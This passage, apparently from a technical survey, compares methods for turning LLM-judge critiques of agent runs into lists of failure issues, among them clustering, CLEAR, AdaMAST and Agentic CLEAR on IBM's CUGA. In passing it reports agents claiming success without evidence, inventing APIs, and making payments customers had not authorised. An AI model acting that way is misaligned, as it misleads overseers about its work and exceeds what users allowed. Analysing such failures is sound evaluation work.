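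> The writer finished the text but never called the save tool, so no report was delivered. The writer should save the report before ending the run. This issue occurs at the delivery stage when a task requires a file.

An embedding model converts this text for each failure r into a list of numbers, φ(r). The next step subtracts the average embedding of the whole corpus, φ̄, and rescales the result to length 1:

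ψ(r) = (φ(r) − φ̄) / |φ(r) − φ̄|

The similarity of two failures is then ψ(r) · ψ(r′), the cosine similarity of their embeddings after subtracting the corpus average. All of these texts describe an agent failing at a task, so their embeddings point in roughly the same direction before the subtraction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. Subtracting a corpus average of (3, 3) leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose similarity is 0.

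In a small test, Huang and colleagues used twelve failures that people had sorted into three kinds. Before subtraction, the average similarity was 0.704 within a kind and 0.656 between kinds. Afterwards, the averages were 0.027 and −0.135, so the gap more than tripled.

Next, the method decides which pairs of failures to link. The same language model acts as a pairwise judge, which reads two explanations and decides whether they describe the same mechanism. It first labels a sample of pairs from the full range of similarities, and the labels fix two thresholds:

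- The upper threshold is the lowest value for which the judge calls at least 90% of the sampled pairs at or above it the same.
- The lower threshold is the highest value for which the judge calls at least 98% of the sampled pairs at or below it different.

The method links every pair above the upper threshold and no pair below the lower one. It sends a pair between the thresholds to the judge only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Of the 461,280 possible pairs among 961 failures, the method sent 7,449 to the judge.

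The upper threshold was 0.630, 0.592 and 0.568 on collections of 664, 940 and 1,244 failures, respectively. As with the product reviews, a threshold copied from another pool may be wrong, and calibration avoids guessing it.

### Chains of similar critiques

Links between pairs don't yet make good groups. Suppose the three missing-file critiques have these similarities, and for simplicity the method links every pair above 0.60:

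| Pair | Similarity | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Runs 23 and 88 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Runs 88 and 140 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Runs 23 and 140 | 0.18 | No |

If a group includes every critique connected by a path of links, all three critiques belong together. This puts run 23, where the writer never tried to save, in the same group as run 140, where it kept trying. With hundreds of critiques, a chain of links that each look reasonable can connect a critique about a missing folder to one about a misread question. Agglomerative clustering with single linkage has the same weakness.

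ProbeAgent therefore checks each group as a whole. A group K with more than one failure must satisfy

d_in(K) − d_out(K) ≥ μ

where d_in is the average similarity over all pairs in the group, d_out is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it, and μ is a margin that the user sets. The aim is to have as few groups as possible while meeting this condition. An exact search would be slow, so the method takes each group that fails, removes its weakest links one at a time until it splits, and checks the parts again.

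In the example, d_in is (0.62 + 0.70 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.50. Suppose μ is 0.05 and the most similar critique outside the group has a similarity of 0.55 to run 140. The difference is −0.05, which is below μ, so the group fails. Removing the weakest link, 0.62, separates run 23. The remaining pair has a d_in of 0.70, and the most similar critique outside it is now run 23's, at 0.62. The difference is 0.08, which is above μ, so the pair passes. Run 23 forms its own group because the condition does not apply to single failures.

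The method grouped the two failed saves together, which matches their causes. But this depends on the similarities being right. If run 88 had been closer to run 23, the method would have grouped a failed save with an early stop.

Once the groups are final, a language model writes a description of each one. The description must fit every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. Otherwise the group remains unresolved, as 29 of 565 groups did when Huang and colleagues ran the method on all 1,244 failures. This check addresses the naming problem in the medical notes, because a label about omissions would not fit an invented allergy.

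### What each part contributes

Huang and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time on 961 failures, with μ at 0.05. They withheld a quarter of the failures from the grouping. A model then read the group descriptions and assigned each withheld failure to a group, or to none. For each assignment, the pairwise judge compared the failure with the group's first member. Held-out agreement is the share of assignments that the judge confirmed.

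| Version | Groups | Held-out agreement | Pairs sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 91.8% | 7,449 |
| No group-level condition | 23 | 78.0% | 7,449 |
| Fixed thresholds | 500 | 90.8% | 6,789 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 506 | 93.3% | 2,614 |
| 30 nearest neighbours | 505 | 92.4% | 14,297 |
| Single threshold | 500 | 92.1% | 0 |

The group-level condition makes by far the largest difference. Without it, one of the 23 groups contained 650 of the 961 failures. A second evaluation gave 91.4% with the condition and 70.7% without it.

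The pairwise judge adds much less. A single threshold with no judge calls did as well as the full method, and the other changes moved agreement by at most 1.5 percentage points. A team with a limited budget could probably skip the judge calls and keep the group-level condition.

Held-out agreement is a generous measure, though. The same language model wrote the explanations and descriptions, assigned the failures and confirmed the assignments, so the figure partly reflects how consistent that model is with itself. The measure also excludes withheld failures that matched no description, so a method can score well with hundreds of very narrow groups even if they fit few new failures.

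That matters here because 381 of the 505 groups contain a single failure. The other 124 are still too many to read in a couple of minutes. Huang and colleagues present the fine detail as an advantage over broad fixed categories, and it may be one for somebody studying a single kind of failure. Lowering the margin μ from 0.05 to 0.02 helped only a little. On the full 1,244 failures, it cut the number of groups from 659 to 565, 361 of which contained a single failure.

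The formula may explain some of this fragmentation. It compares the average similarity inside a group with the maximum similarity to anything outside it, so one similar critique outside can break up a sound group. For example, suppose ten critiques all have a similarity of 0.62 to one another, and an outsider has a similarity of 0.58 to one of them. The difference is 0.04, so a method that requires a margin of 0.05 splits the group. Critiques on opposite sides of the split are now outsiders to each other, with a similarity of 0.62. The difference drops to zero, and the method keeps splitting until ten single critiques remain. Real similarities are less uniform, so some groups survive.

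### Grouping steps instead of critiques

Every method so far needs a language model to describe each failure before the grouping starts. For a system that produces millions of steps, this may cost too much. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a tool that avoids most of the cost by grouping the steps themselves, without critiques. It arranges them in a tree of clusters and can use any of three methods at each level. The last row of this table is not one of them, and gives the cost of a large language model for comparison:

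| Method | Cost per step | Coverage | What puts a step in a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with k-means | Low, paid once | Full | Closeness to the cluster's centre |
| Text patterns | None | Partial | Particular words or symbols |
| Small decision model | Medium | Full | A written definition |
| Large language model | High | Full | A written definition |

A text pattern might find every step that contains a certain error message. A decision model chooses from a fixed set of answers and returns probabilities without writing any text, so it costs much less than a large language model. The two methods work well together. For example, a pattern can pick out the failed searches so that the decision model has to sort only those.

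Dar designed Taxi for millions of steps and demonstrated it on 87,140 steps from 10,515 runs, in which four agents decided whether warnings from a code scanner were genuine. Text patterns sorted the steps by behaviour, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Embeddings, used much as in the puzzle study, sorted them by subject, such as database queries or redirects.

The subject clusters still show a developer where the agents fail, but not what they do wrong. All four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on certain warnings about web pages and network security.

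Grouping the steps of agent runs can also uncover problems that a judge would have little reason to mention. In one deployed system, users found a faulty tool by looking at a cluster of searches that had returned nothing. The tool reported no match for valid search patterns. The agents tried something else and often completed the task, so a judge reading one of those runs would probably have seen a sensible response to an empty result.

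However, most clusters of steps contain ordinary work, and someone has to find the ones that show a problem. To get closer to a list of issues, Dar had a decision model score 11,760 steps for signs of a mistake, which took under five minutes. An automated procedure then built 28 categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps in about eight minutes. One group of categories covers conclusions drawn from a failed or empty search. The procedure found at least 5.6 of these per 1,000 steps with DeepSeek R1 and almost none with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taxi's use of decision models is still experimental, and nobody has tested it across the whole system.

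Taxi also still needs extra work to handle multi-agent systems. To get issues for each node of the report-writing system, a developer would probably have to separate the planner's, searcher's and writer's steps before clustering them. Even then, clustering single steps wouldn't reveal a failure like the planner's overlapping questions.

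## Having a language model write the list of issues

A language model can write the list of issues before grouping the critiques, whereas clustering forms the groups first and names them afterwards. The model reads some critiques, writes down the issues it finds, merges any that overlap, and then matches each critique to the finished list. This requires no similarity threshold, and an issue can describe what many critiques have in common without copying the wording of one of them. A critique that contains two complaints can also count towards two issues, while most clustering methods would put it in one group.

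The main difficulty is the number of critiques. A model may lose track when it reads several hundred at once, but if it reads a few at a time, it never sees them all together. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, and each one affects which issues end up on the list.

### CLEAR

Yehudai and colleagues built CLEAR in 2025 to analyse single responses from a language model. Suppose a developer runs its language-model version, the alternative to key point analysis, on the searcher's 800 critiques, 500 of which have a perfect score. The steps are:

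1. Set aside the critiques with a perfect score, which leaves 300.
2. Have a language model write a short summary of each remaining critique, one call at a time.
3. Show the model up to 150 of these summaries and ask which issues recur.
4. Ask it to remove duplicates and consolidate the list, which must contain between 3 and 15 issues.
5. Show it each of the 300 critiques with the list, and ask which issues the critique expresses.
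6. Count the matches for each issue.

Steps 2 and 5 use nearly all the compute. Each step makes one call per critique, so together they make about 2N calls for N critiques. In this example that is roughly 600 calls, on top of the 800 that produced the critiques.

Step 3 receives only half of the 300 summaries. Matching still covers all 300 critiques, but it can only find issues already on the list, so a failure that appears only in the omitted half is not counted.

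How the tool picks the 150 summaries therefore matters. If the requests about medicine come first in the developer's file, the first 150 summaries will mostly describe medical searches, while a random 150 would represent the whole pool. Yehudai and colleagues don't explain how the tool chooses, either in the paper or in the README of their code repository. The README now covers agent runs as well but doesn't list the current limits. Developers who rely on the tool should check the code for the selection method and the limits.

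The paper's example output comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with GPT-4o judging the answers of Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral dates from 2023 and current models rarely fail such problems, so the list is useful only as an illustration of the format. This is a shortened version:

| Issue | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No issue found | 78.4% |
| Calculation errors, including rounding | 13.2% |
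| Problem misunderstood | 11.8% |
| Some of the given information missed or misread | 5.8% |
| Steps left out | 5.5% |
| Faulty logic in a clear explanation | 4.3% |
| Wrong concept or method | 3.3% |
| Needless complexity or irrelevant detail | 2.6% |
| Units mishandled | 0.6% |
| Result not checked | 0.2% |

The percentages add up to 125.7% because one response can have several issues. The nine issues add up to 47.3%, and 21.6% of responses had at least one, so flagged responses had about 2.2 issues on average. A model that misunderstands a problem may well also leave out a step and get the arithmetic wrong.

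A second table in the paper lists the same nine issues for Mixtral on GSM8K, but with different percentages. Calculation errors are at 7.4% instead of 13.2%, just behind misunderstood problems at 7.5%, and the share with no issue is higher, at 83.7%. Yehudai and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since the issues are the same, it probably arose when a model judged the responses or matched the critiques to issues. A developer who used the top of the list to decide what to fix first could have chosen differently depending on the table.

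The choice of model also affects the list of issues. GPT-4o wrote nine issues, mostly short and distinct, while Llama 3.3 70B wrote six, some of them long and broad, such as "Failure to account for all relevant variables, conditions, or scenarios". Key point analysis produced an issue that was too specific, "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect", and matched it to 11.2% of responses. That many responses are unlikely to have gone wrong at exactly the seventh step, so most of them probably had calculation errors elsewhere.

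The list can also reflect what the developer told the judge to look for. On TechQA, a set of technical support questions, 51.9% of Mixtral's responses had no listed issue when the judge received a general prompt. With specific criteria, that share fell to 18.5%, and unsupported or speculative information appeared as an issue in 31.8% of responses. But the list no longer included answers that broke off abruptly, an issue found with the general prompt. A developer who supplies criteria may therefore get them back as issues and miss failures that nobody expected.

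### One critique at a time

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025) avoids long prompts by adding critiques to the list one by one. The first critique creates an issue. For each later critique, a language model reads it along with the current list, then either picks an existing issue or answers that none fits. Picking an issue raises its count by one; if none fits, a language model writes a name and a short description for a new issue in response to another prompt.

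The method processes every critique and needs no separate matching pass. For 300 critiques, it needs 299 decisions plus one call for each new issue. But each decision depends on the list produced by the previous one, so the calls must run one after another, whereas most of CLEAR's can run at the same time.

The issues can also depend on the order of the critiques. Suppose the searcher's pool starts with the critique of run 12, which is that the pages date from 2021 and 2022. The model creates the issue "returns outdated sources" and later creates a separate issue for a complaint about a press release. If the pool instead starts with the critique of run 164, which is about a press release with old market data, the model might create the issue "relies on unsuitable sources". Both kinds of complaint fit that issue, so the model adds later critiques of either kind to it, and the developer gets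 one broad issue instead of two specific ones.

The method never splits or rewrites an issue, and it never moves a critique to a later issue that fits it better. A final matching pass like CLEAR's would move those critiques, but it would require one more call per critique.

Chirkova and colleagues tested the method on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, maths and question answering. For each dataset, an annotator described the problem in each output and then grouped the problems. GPT-4o's description matched the annotator's in 66.3% of cases, according to a third model that compared the two. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were logical errors. In one case, an answer failed because the scoring rule searched for a name in Russian and the response gave it in English. GPT-4o blamed extra information in the response, but that wouldn't affect whether the search found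 the name.

The researchers compared the groupings with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is based on how often two groupings agree, across all pairs of errors, on whether to put the pair together. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The researchers also made a synthetic test by having GPT-4o reword known issues many times, so they knew the correct groups.

| Method | Agreement on real errors | Agreement on synthetic errors |
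|---|---|---|
| One at a time, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| All in one prompt, GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| One at a time, Gemini 2 Flash | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| All in one prompt, Gemini 2 Flash | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| One at a time, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| All in one prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The main evidence for processing items one at a time is the synthetic test. GPT-4o grouped 100 items perfectly when they were all in one prompt, but its score fell to 0.05 with 1,000. The searcher's pool is somewhere between those sizes. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, and even in this test Gemini did better with a single prompt. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the clustering methods, because they used BERT embeddings that were several years old.

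On real errors, every method scored close to chance. Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the reports resemble those of human annotators, but only some of the issue names do, and the groups behind the names mostly don't. Wrong descriptions explain only part of the gap, because on school maths GPT-4o described 88% of the errors correctly and its groups still scored only 0.04 (for just 17 errors). On a set of pizza orders, the annotator had separate groups for wrong toppings and wrong variables, and the model merged them into "Entity Mislabeling". People also differ in how finely they divide errors, so two annotators might not have scored very highly against each other either.

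A later method lets the model revise an issue as it goes. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, describe Forge, a program that improves an agent's prompts and creates new training tasks from its failures. It works from failed runs and their feedback instead of a judge's critiques. For each failure, a language model reads the trace and the current list, then does one of three things:

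- It assigns the failure to an existing issue.
- It creates a new issue.
- It rewrites the name or description of an existing issue and then assigns the failure to it.

The prompt instructs the model to group failures by how they came about, not by topic, and to prefer an existing issue if it covers the failure. In one run on AppWorld, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It missed one of the six artists because it read only the first page of results. In another failure, on the payment app Venmo, the agent accepted only two of ten payment requests, again because it read only the first page. Forge put both under "incomplete paginated search". Clustering by topic would probably have separated the music failure from the payment failure.

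Rewriting an issue's description can correct one that was too narrow at first, but it can also make the issue drift. The model sees only the issues' names and descriptions, not the failures already filed under them, so it can't check whether a new description still fits those failures. The instruction to prefer existing issues may add to the drift, since a broad issue tends to attract more failures. On the four benchmarks that Yuan and Qian examined most closely, the lists had between 5 and 21 issues, so they didn't shrink to a few catch-all issues. But Forge starts a new list each time it creates tasks, which limits drift.

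The evidence that these groups are sound is indirect. Forge's average score on eight benchmarks was 62.4 when it created tasks from random examples and 68.2 when it had a memory of grouped failures. That is a sizeable gain, but even a rough grouping might have produced more useful tasks.

### Batches and a cap

A compromise is to read critiques in large batches and revise the list after each batch. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare the errors of 83 language models on 35 datasets. The analysis used about a tenth of the failures, or some 7,000 wrong answers.

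A language model first compares each wrong answer with a reference or with correct answers from other models, where these exist. It finds the first major error and gives it a short label. The labels then go through these stages:

1. The model reads a first batch of up to 500 labels, with the number of times each occurs, and drafts a list of categories.
2. It reads another batch, rates the current list from 0 to 100 and revises it. This repeats for as many batches as necessary.
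3. It reviews the final list for overlaps and unclear wording.
4. It assigns the labels to categories, 50 at a time, with one category for each label.

The method can then repeat the process within each category to produce narrower ones, up to three layers deep. Because it handles labels in batches, the whole analysis took only about 7,200 calls, just over one per wrong answer.

The first batch has more influence than the others, because the model drafts the list from it and only edits that draft later. The default limit of 25 categories could strengthen this effect, because once the list is full, a failure that first appears in the tenth batch can only get a category if the model merges or removes another. The published list has 17 main categories, so the limit didn't matter there. The review in stage 3 is also risky, because the model sees the list without any labels and could merge two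 categories that look alike in the list but contain different errors.

The prompts also favour general names, giving "Factual Error" as a better category than "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". General names make sense for comparing models across medicine, maths and programming, but a developer with one system would usually want the more specific name. The narrower layers restore only some of the detail. One response stated that John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem but left out the marriage that gave him the title. This error went under "Missing Required Element", then "Missing Contextual Details", then "Background Context Omission", and a reader still has to open the individual error to learn what was missing.

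Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the list covered 95.2% of the errors, though broad categories such as "Logical Reasoning Error" make high coverage easier to achieve. They also showed a second language model each sampled error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong, so the test is weak evidence that the method can separate similar categories, such as faulty reasoning and incomplete reasoning.

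### Broad headings first

Another way to limit the effect of batches is to choose the main headings in advance and fill them in from the data. Pitre and colleagues did this for their 3,211 failed discussions between agents, using six headings: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed run and wrote three to eight tags describing what went wrong. It sorted the tags under the headings and left out any that fitted poorly. After merging near-duplicates, it read 50 sampled tags for each heading and proposed five or six issues. The researchers then removed redundant issues by hand.

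Fifty tags are a small sample of such a large collection, but the next step partly makes up for this. The researchers clustered the tags that had not fitted any existing issue, trying between 5 and 100 clusters. Another model reviewed each cluster and decided whether it belonged to an existing issue or needed a new one. CLEAR has no equivalent step, so a failure missing from its 150 summaries is never added to its list.

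The researchers also split any issue with more than 600 tags, such as premature consensus, where the agents settle on an answer too soon. The final list has 24 issues under the six headings, and 11 narrower ones below them. To check for gaps, annotators described the errors in 200 failed runs without seeing the list, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its specific issues.

The researchers supplied the headings, which affect what the list seems to show. For example, agents may drift away from a correct answer during a discussion. Pitre and colleagues file this under consensus if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and under recovery if the agents lose a correction they already had. A developer looking for every case of drift has to combine the cases from two issues.

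Recovery failures appear in 94.9% of the failed runs. The figure is high partly because of how broad the heading is, since a group of agents that makes an early mistake and ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition. The narrower issues under the heading are more useful because they can show whether the agents ignored a correction or never received one.

### AdaMAST's eight steps

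The methods so far check the finished list lightly or not at all before using it. AdaMAST, the method that Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues used to induce their failure taxonomies, includes a formal test. It works directly from traces and builds a draft in eight steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain, its terms and its common errors.
2. It works out what role each node plays and how the nodes connect. A simple program also looks for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and tool errors.
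3. The model writes issues that concern the system as a whole.
4. It writes issues for particular roles.
5. It writes issues that depend on knowledge of the domain.
6. It removes duplicates across these three groups.
7. It checks the names, and whether each issue is in the right group and has the right role.
8. It looks for remaining overlaps and gaps, and makes repairs.

In each of steps 3 to 5, the model makes two separate attempts at writing issues, and another call combines them. A normal draft takes 17 calls before any repairs, far fewer than CLEAR's 600 in the earlier example, but those 17 calls only produce the list. The model would still have to read every run to count how often each issue occurs.

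In steps 3 and 5, the model first suggests failures that are likely in a system of this kind, then keeps the ones that the traces support. This probably helps it find failures for which a small sample contains little evidence. It may also favour familiar failures, because the model checks the traces for failures it has already suggested.

AdaMAST sets no fixed limit on the number of issues. Across 203 lists, the median fell from 24 issues in the first draft to 20 in the final version, and the final lists ranged from 6 to 54 issues. Most lists became shorter, but 15 grew. For one system that solves maths problems, the model listed 13 issues after reading 5 traces and 21 after reading 40, although it listed one fewer after reading 20 than after reading 10. A longer list could therefore mean that the system fails in more ways, or only that the model read more traces.

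### The agreement gate

Before anyone uses the list, four language models test it on five traces that weren't used to write it. Each model first looks for errors on its own, and the method keeps only errors that at least two models found. The models then decide which group each error belongs to, assign an issue to it and discuss their disagreements for up to two rounds. The list passes if their average agreement reaches a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and the issues cover at least 70% of the failures. Otherwise the method merges, adds or relabels issues and tries again with new traces, up to five times.

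*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose they check 50 runs for outdated sources. Each finds them in 25 runs, and they agree on 40 of the 50, so p_o is 0.80. Two people who each marked half the runs at random would agree half the time, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60, which is below the gate's threshold. They would have to agree on 44 runs to pass.

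Kappa is stricter when an issue is rare. Suppose each annotator finds an invented source in 3 of the 50 runs, but they have only one of those runs in common. They agree on 46 runs, or 92%. Two people who each marked 3 runs at random would agree on about 89%, so kappa is only 0.29.

The gate uses the average kappa across the six pairs of annotators, so the four models can pass even if three agree perfectly and the fourth agrees with each of them at only 0.50. The threshold also applies to broad areas of failure, not individual issues, so two models could choose different issues for the same error and still count as agreeing if both issues belong to the same area.

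Passing the gate shows that several models can use the list in the same way, but it doesn't show that the issues are true. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge this and test the issues separately against human labels. Suppose the searcher sets a date filter correctly but a faulty search tool ignores it, and the list contains the issue "searcher ignores the date in the request". Four models that see only a request for recent data and a page of old results might all choose this issue. Their kappa would be 1, and all four would be wrong. Using models from different companies only partly helps, since Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and still made many of the same mistakes.

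The repairs can also make a list less useful. When the annotators keep confusing two issues, one remedy is to merge them. In 32 recorded first rounds of revision, 21 lists became shorter and only two became longer. Merging two issues is right if they describe the same failure. But the annotators might also confuse "returns outdated sources" with "uses press releases as evidence", because many press releases are old. Merging those would raise agreement but bring back the vague issue "poor source quality".

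## Separate lists for each component and for the whole system

Every method so far turns one pool of critiques into one list, so the developer still has to decide which critiques to pool. If all 1,200 step critiques from the report-writing system went into a single pool, the searcher's problems would probably dominate the list, because the searcher makes two thirds of the calls. An issue like "misses part of the request" also wouldn't show which node to repair.

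Agentic CLEAR, which Yehudai and colleagues released in May 2026, has one pool of critiques for each node and one for whole runs. It applies CLEAR's aggregation steps to each pool separately. For the report-writing system, this produces four lists of issues, one each for the planner, the searcher, the writer and the whole system.

### The algorithm

Agentic CLEAR starts from N tasks. Running the agent on task x_n produces the trace

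t_n = {(i_k, o_k, a_k)}, k = 1, …, K_n

where i_k is the input of the kth model call, o_k is its output, a_k is the node that made the call, and K_n is the number of calls in the run. Only model calls count as steps, because they drive the system's decisions and are its least predictable part. A tool's result reaches the judge of a step only if that step's input contains it.

The judge then writes step, whole-run and checklist critiques. The step critique of each pair (i_k, o_k) goes into the pool of node a_k, while the run critique and the checklist critique both go into the system pool. Writing the checklist takes a call of its own, so each run needs K_n + 3 judge calls. For the report-writing system's 200 runs, that makes 1,800 calls. When all the critiques are in their pools, the same aggregator processes each one:

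I_node[a] = CLEAR(Φ_node[a]), for each node a

I_sys = CLEAR(Φ_sys)

Here Φ is a pool and I is the list of issues produced from it. The tool links each issue to the steps or runs where it occurred, so a developer can open those examples.

Suppose the request in run 31 is to compare the rules on electric scooters in Paris, Madrid and Berlin. The planner writes two questions about Paris and two about Madrid. The searcher finds good sources for all four, and the writer, which receives only the questions and the findings, summarises them accurately. The judge might write these critiques:

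| What the judge reads | Critique | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's call | No question covers Berlin. | Planner |
| Searcher's four calls | Relevant and current sources (perfect scores). | Searcher |
| Writer's call | Clear and faithful to the findings (perfect score). | Writer |
| Whole run | The report leaves out Berlin. | System |
| Whole run, with checklist | Paris and Madrid covered, Berlin missing. | System |

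CLEAR sets aside the perfect scores, which leaves one critique in the planner's pool and two in the system pool. If enough other runs go wrong in the same way, the planner's list will include "questions leave out part of the request", and the system list will include "report leaves out part of the request".

The system pool now contains 400 critiques from 200 runs, and run 31 has contributed the same complaint twice. Counting matching critiques would overstate how common the issue is, so the developer should count distinct runs instead. Checklist critiques would also bring any unfair criteria into the pool, such as those that reward an agent for breaking a refund policy. The published system lists may have avoided both problems, because Yehudai and colleagues mention only whole-run critiques when describing what they aggregated in their experiments.

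### Planning and execution in CUGA

The node-level findings come from one agent, CUGA, which IBM built for office automation. Yehudai and colleagues analysed 417 of its runs on AppWorld, with GPT-4o as the agent's model and GPT-5 as the judge. CUGA's TaskDecompositionAgent splits a request into subtasks, and its ShortlisterAgent picks the relevant APIs (functions that an app offers to other programs) from a catalogue.

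Malformed JSON appeared on nearly every node's list. JSON is the structured text format the nodes use to pass data to each other. The other issues varied with each node's job. The TaskDecompositionAgent put subtasks in an illogical order, the ShortlisterAgent listed APIs that weren't in the catalogue, and the APICodePlannerAgent didn't account for some APIs returning their results over several pages. That last issue is specific enough that a developer could act on it by adding an instruction about multiple pages to the node's prompt.

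Yehudai and colleagues classify the APICodePlannerAgent as an execution node and conclude that CUGA invents things mainly while planning rather than executing. However, the boundary between planning and execution is unclear. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026), another IBM study of CUGA, describes this node's output as a plan that a separate CodeAgent turns into a program.

The conclusion may also depend on what the judge could check. The shortlister's input contains the catalogue, so a judge can check every API it lists against the catalogue. An invented account number in a later step may be harder to catch if nothing in that step's input contradicts it. Two entries on CUGA's system list suggest that the agent did invent some information during execution. It used hard-coded identifiers that it should have looked up, and it claimed success without evidence.

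### The system list beside one node's list

The paper prints the ten most frequent issues for CUGA as a whole and the ten most frequent for its TaskDecompositionAgent. This table pairs entries that cover similar ground, with each one's rank in brackets:

| Subject | Whole system | TaskDecompositionAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | Stops before the core action, such as checking out or sending (4) | Omits the final action or the delivery of the answer (9) |
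| Similar candidates | Matches names unreliably and confuses candidates (5) | Gives too few criteria for choosing among emails or items (5) |
| Obstacles | Doesn't ask for missing information or try a fallback (3) | Makes no provision for absent data or unsupported requests (6) |
| Choice of app | Uses the wrong app or medium (7) | Assigns work to the wrong app or leaves the handoff unclear (4) |
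| Unusual inputs | Mishandles time zones, date boundaries and units (9) | Overlooks boundary dates and different file formats (8) |
| Shopping carts | Proceeds with a cart that contains the wrong items (8) | No counterpart |
| Wording of requests | No counterpart | Paraphrases requests it should pass on word for word (3) |

The unfinished tasks show why it helps to have both lists. The system list shows that CUGA often stops before buying the item or sending the message. The node list shows that the TaskDecompositionAgent sometimes leaves that action out of the subtasks, which may be why. If no subtask includes sending the email, the later nodes can complete every subtask and the email still won't be sent.

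Someone linked the omitted action to the unfinished tasks by noticing that two entries on separately written lists were about the same thing. The algorithm doesn't trace problems between lists, though Yehudai and colleagues describe the node level as tracing this one to the TaskDecompositionAgent. The omitted action might explain most of the unfinished tasks or only a few, since a run can also stop early because a program crashed or a later node gave up. We can't tell which from the ranks, because they come from different pools and the lists don't include counts.

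Judging each step can also flag harmless departures from instructions, such as some of the paraphrased requests. A node's instructions are part of its input, so the judge can penalise any departure from them. The TaskDecompositionAgent is supposed to copy the user's request exactly when a task involves only one app. A paraphrase breaks that rule and sometimes changes an important detail. When it is harmless, a judge reading the whole run would have little reason to mention it.

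### Benchmarks, agents and models

Across all seven combinations of benchmark, agent and model, Yehudai and colleagues obtained 195 system-level issues. Four types kept recurring:

- inefficient tool use, such as repeated calls and badly designed queries;
- poor recovery from errors, such as having no alternative after a tool fails;
- incomplete work, where the agent stops before meeting every goal;
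- output in the wrong format.

The total of 195 issues is a poor measure of how many ways these agents fail. Two judges and seven settings give 14 lists, with an average of about 14 issues each. CLEAR's usual limit is 15 issues per list, and if it applied here, most lists were nearly full. An agent with 40 kinds of failure could then have had a list about as long as that of an agent with 16.

The lists clearly depended on the benchmark. For the same agent (HAL Generalist), model (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and judge (GPT-5), the top ten issues on GAIA and SWE-bench had four in common. The other six on GAIA were mostly about research, such as relying on a copy of a web page when the question named an authoritative source. On SWE-bench they were about software, such as patches that wouldn't apply and missing regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything. The tau2-bench lists included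 payments the customer had not authorised. The prompts contained nothing about any particular benchmark, so these issues came from the traces.

Changing the model made less difference. On GAIA, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had mostly the same issues, although GPT-4.1 tended to give up after errors and Claude tended to contradict itself. Changing the agent from HAL Generalist to Open Deep Research also left the list largely the same. Yehudai and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset affects the types of error more than the agent's architecture does.

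That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a few pairs of lists, compared by reading them. The same issue can appear on two agents' lists even if it affects 5% of one agent's runs and 50% of the other's. There is also no measure of how much a list changes when the same traces go through the pipeline twice, so a small difference between two models could be chance. And lists for the same benchmark may look alike partly because the critiques describe the same tasks, just as critiques can cluster by subject.

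### Faults that several nodes share

Because Agentic CLEAR never compares its lists, a fault that affects every node appears on each node's list, probably in different words. CUGA has eight agents, so a developer might read about malformed JSON seven times and write seven instructions to prevent it.

One repair might be enough to fix an issue that recurs across components. Mulian and colleagues used 15 specialised tools to check CUGA's model calls on 24 AppWorld tasks and found many problems with input and output formats. In one case, the data used the field name "applications" where the format required "available_apps". The fault lay in the exchange between nodes, so correcting it might mean changing either side. The researchers standardised the names across prompts and gave all the agents a shared parser, which tries to read the output strictly and uses more forgiving methods if that fails.

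The system list can suggest that nodes share a fault. For example, the sixth entry in CUGA's system list is for outputs that break the required format. But a judge that reads a whole run may not mention a formatting error if the system recovered from it, so the system list may omit faults that the node lists share.

A developer can connect the lists afterwards through the links to individual runs. Suppose the system issue "report leaves out part of the request" occurs in 30 of the 200 runs, and the planner issue "questions leave out part of the request" occurs in 24. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 24 × 30 / 200 = 3.6 runs. If they occur together in 21, the planner's omissions are a good first thing to investigate. The other nine incomplete reports would still need another explanation, perhaps that the writer dropped a finding. This calculation needs no further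 model calls, but it isn't part of the published algorithm.

### Large pools and small pools

Nodes differ greatly in how often they run. In the study by Mulian and colleagues, CUGA made 590 calls on 24 tasks with GPT-4o, or about 25 per run. At that rate, 417 runs would produce about 10,000 step critiques but only 417 run critiques. A node that works once per run would have 417 critiques, while one that works in a loop could have thousands.

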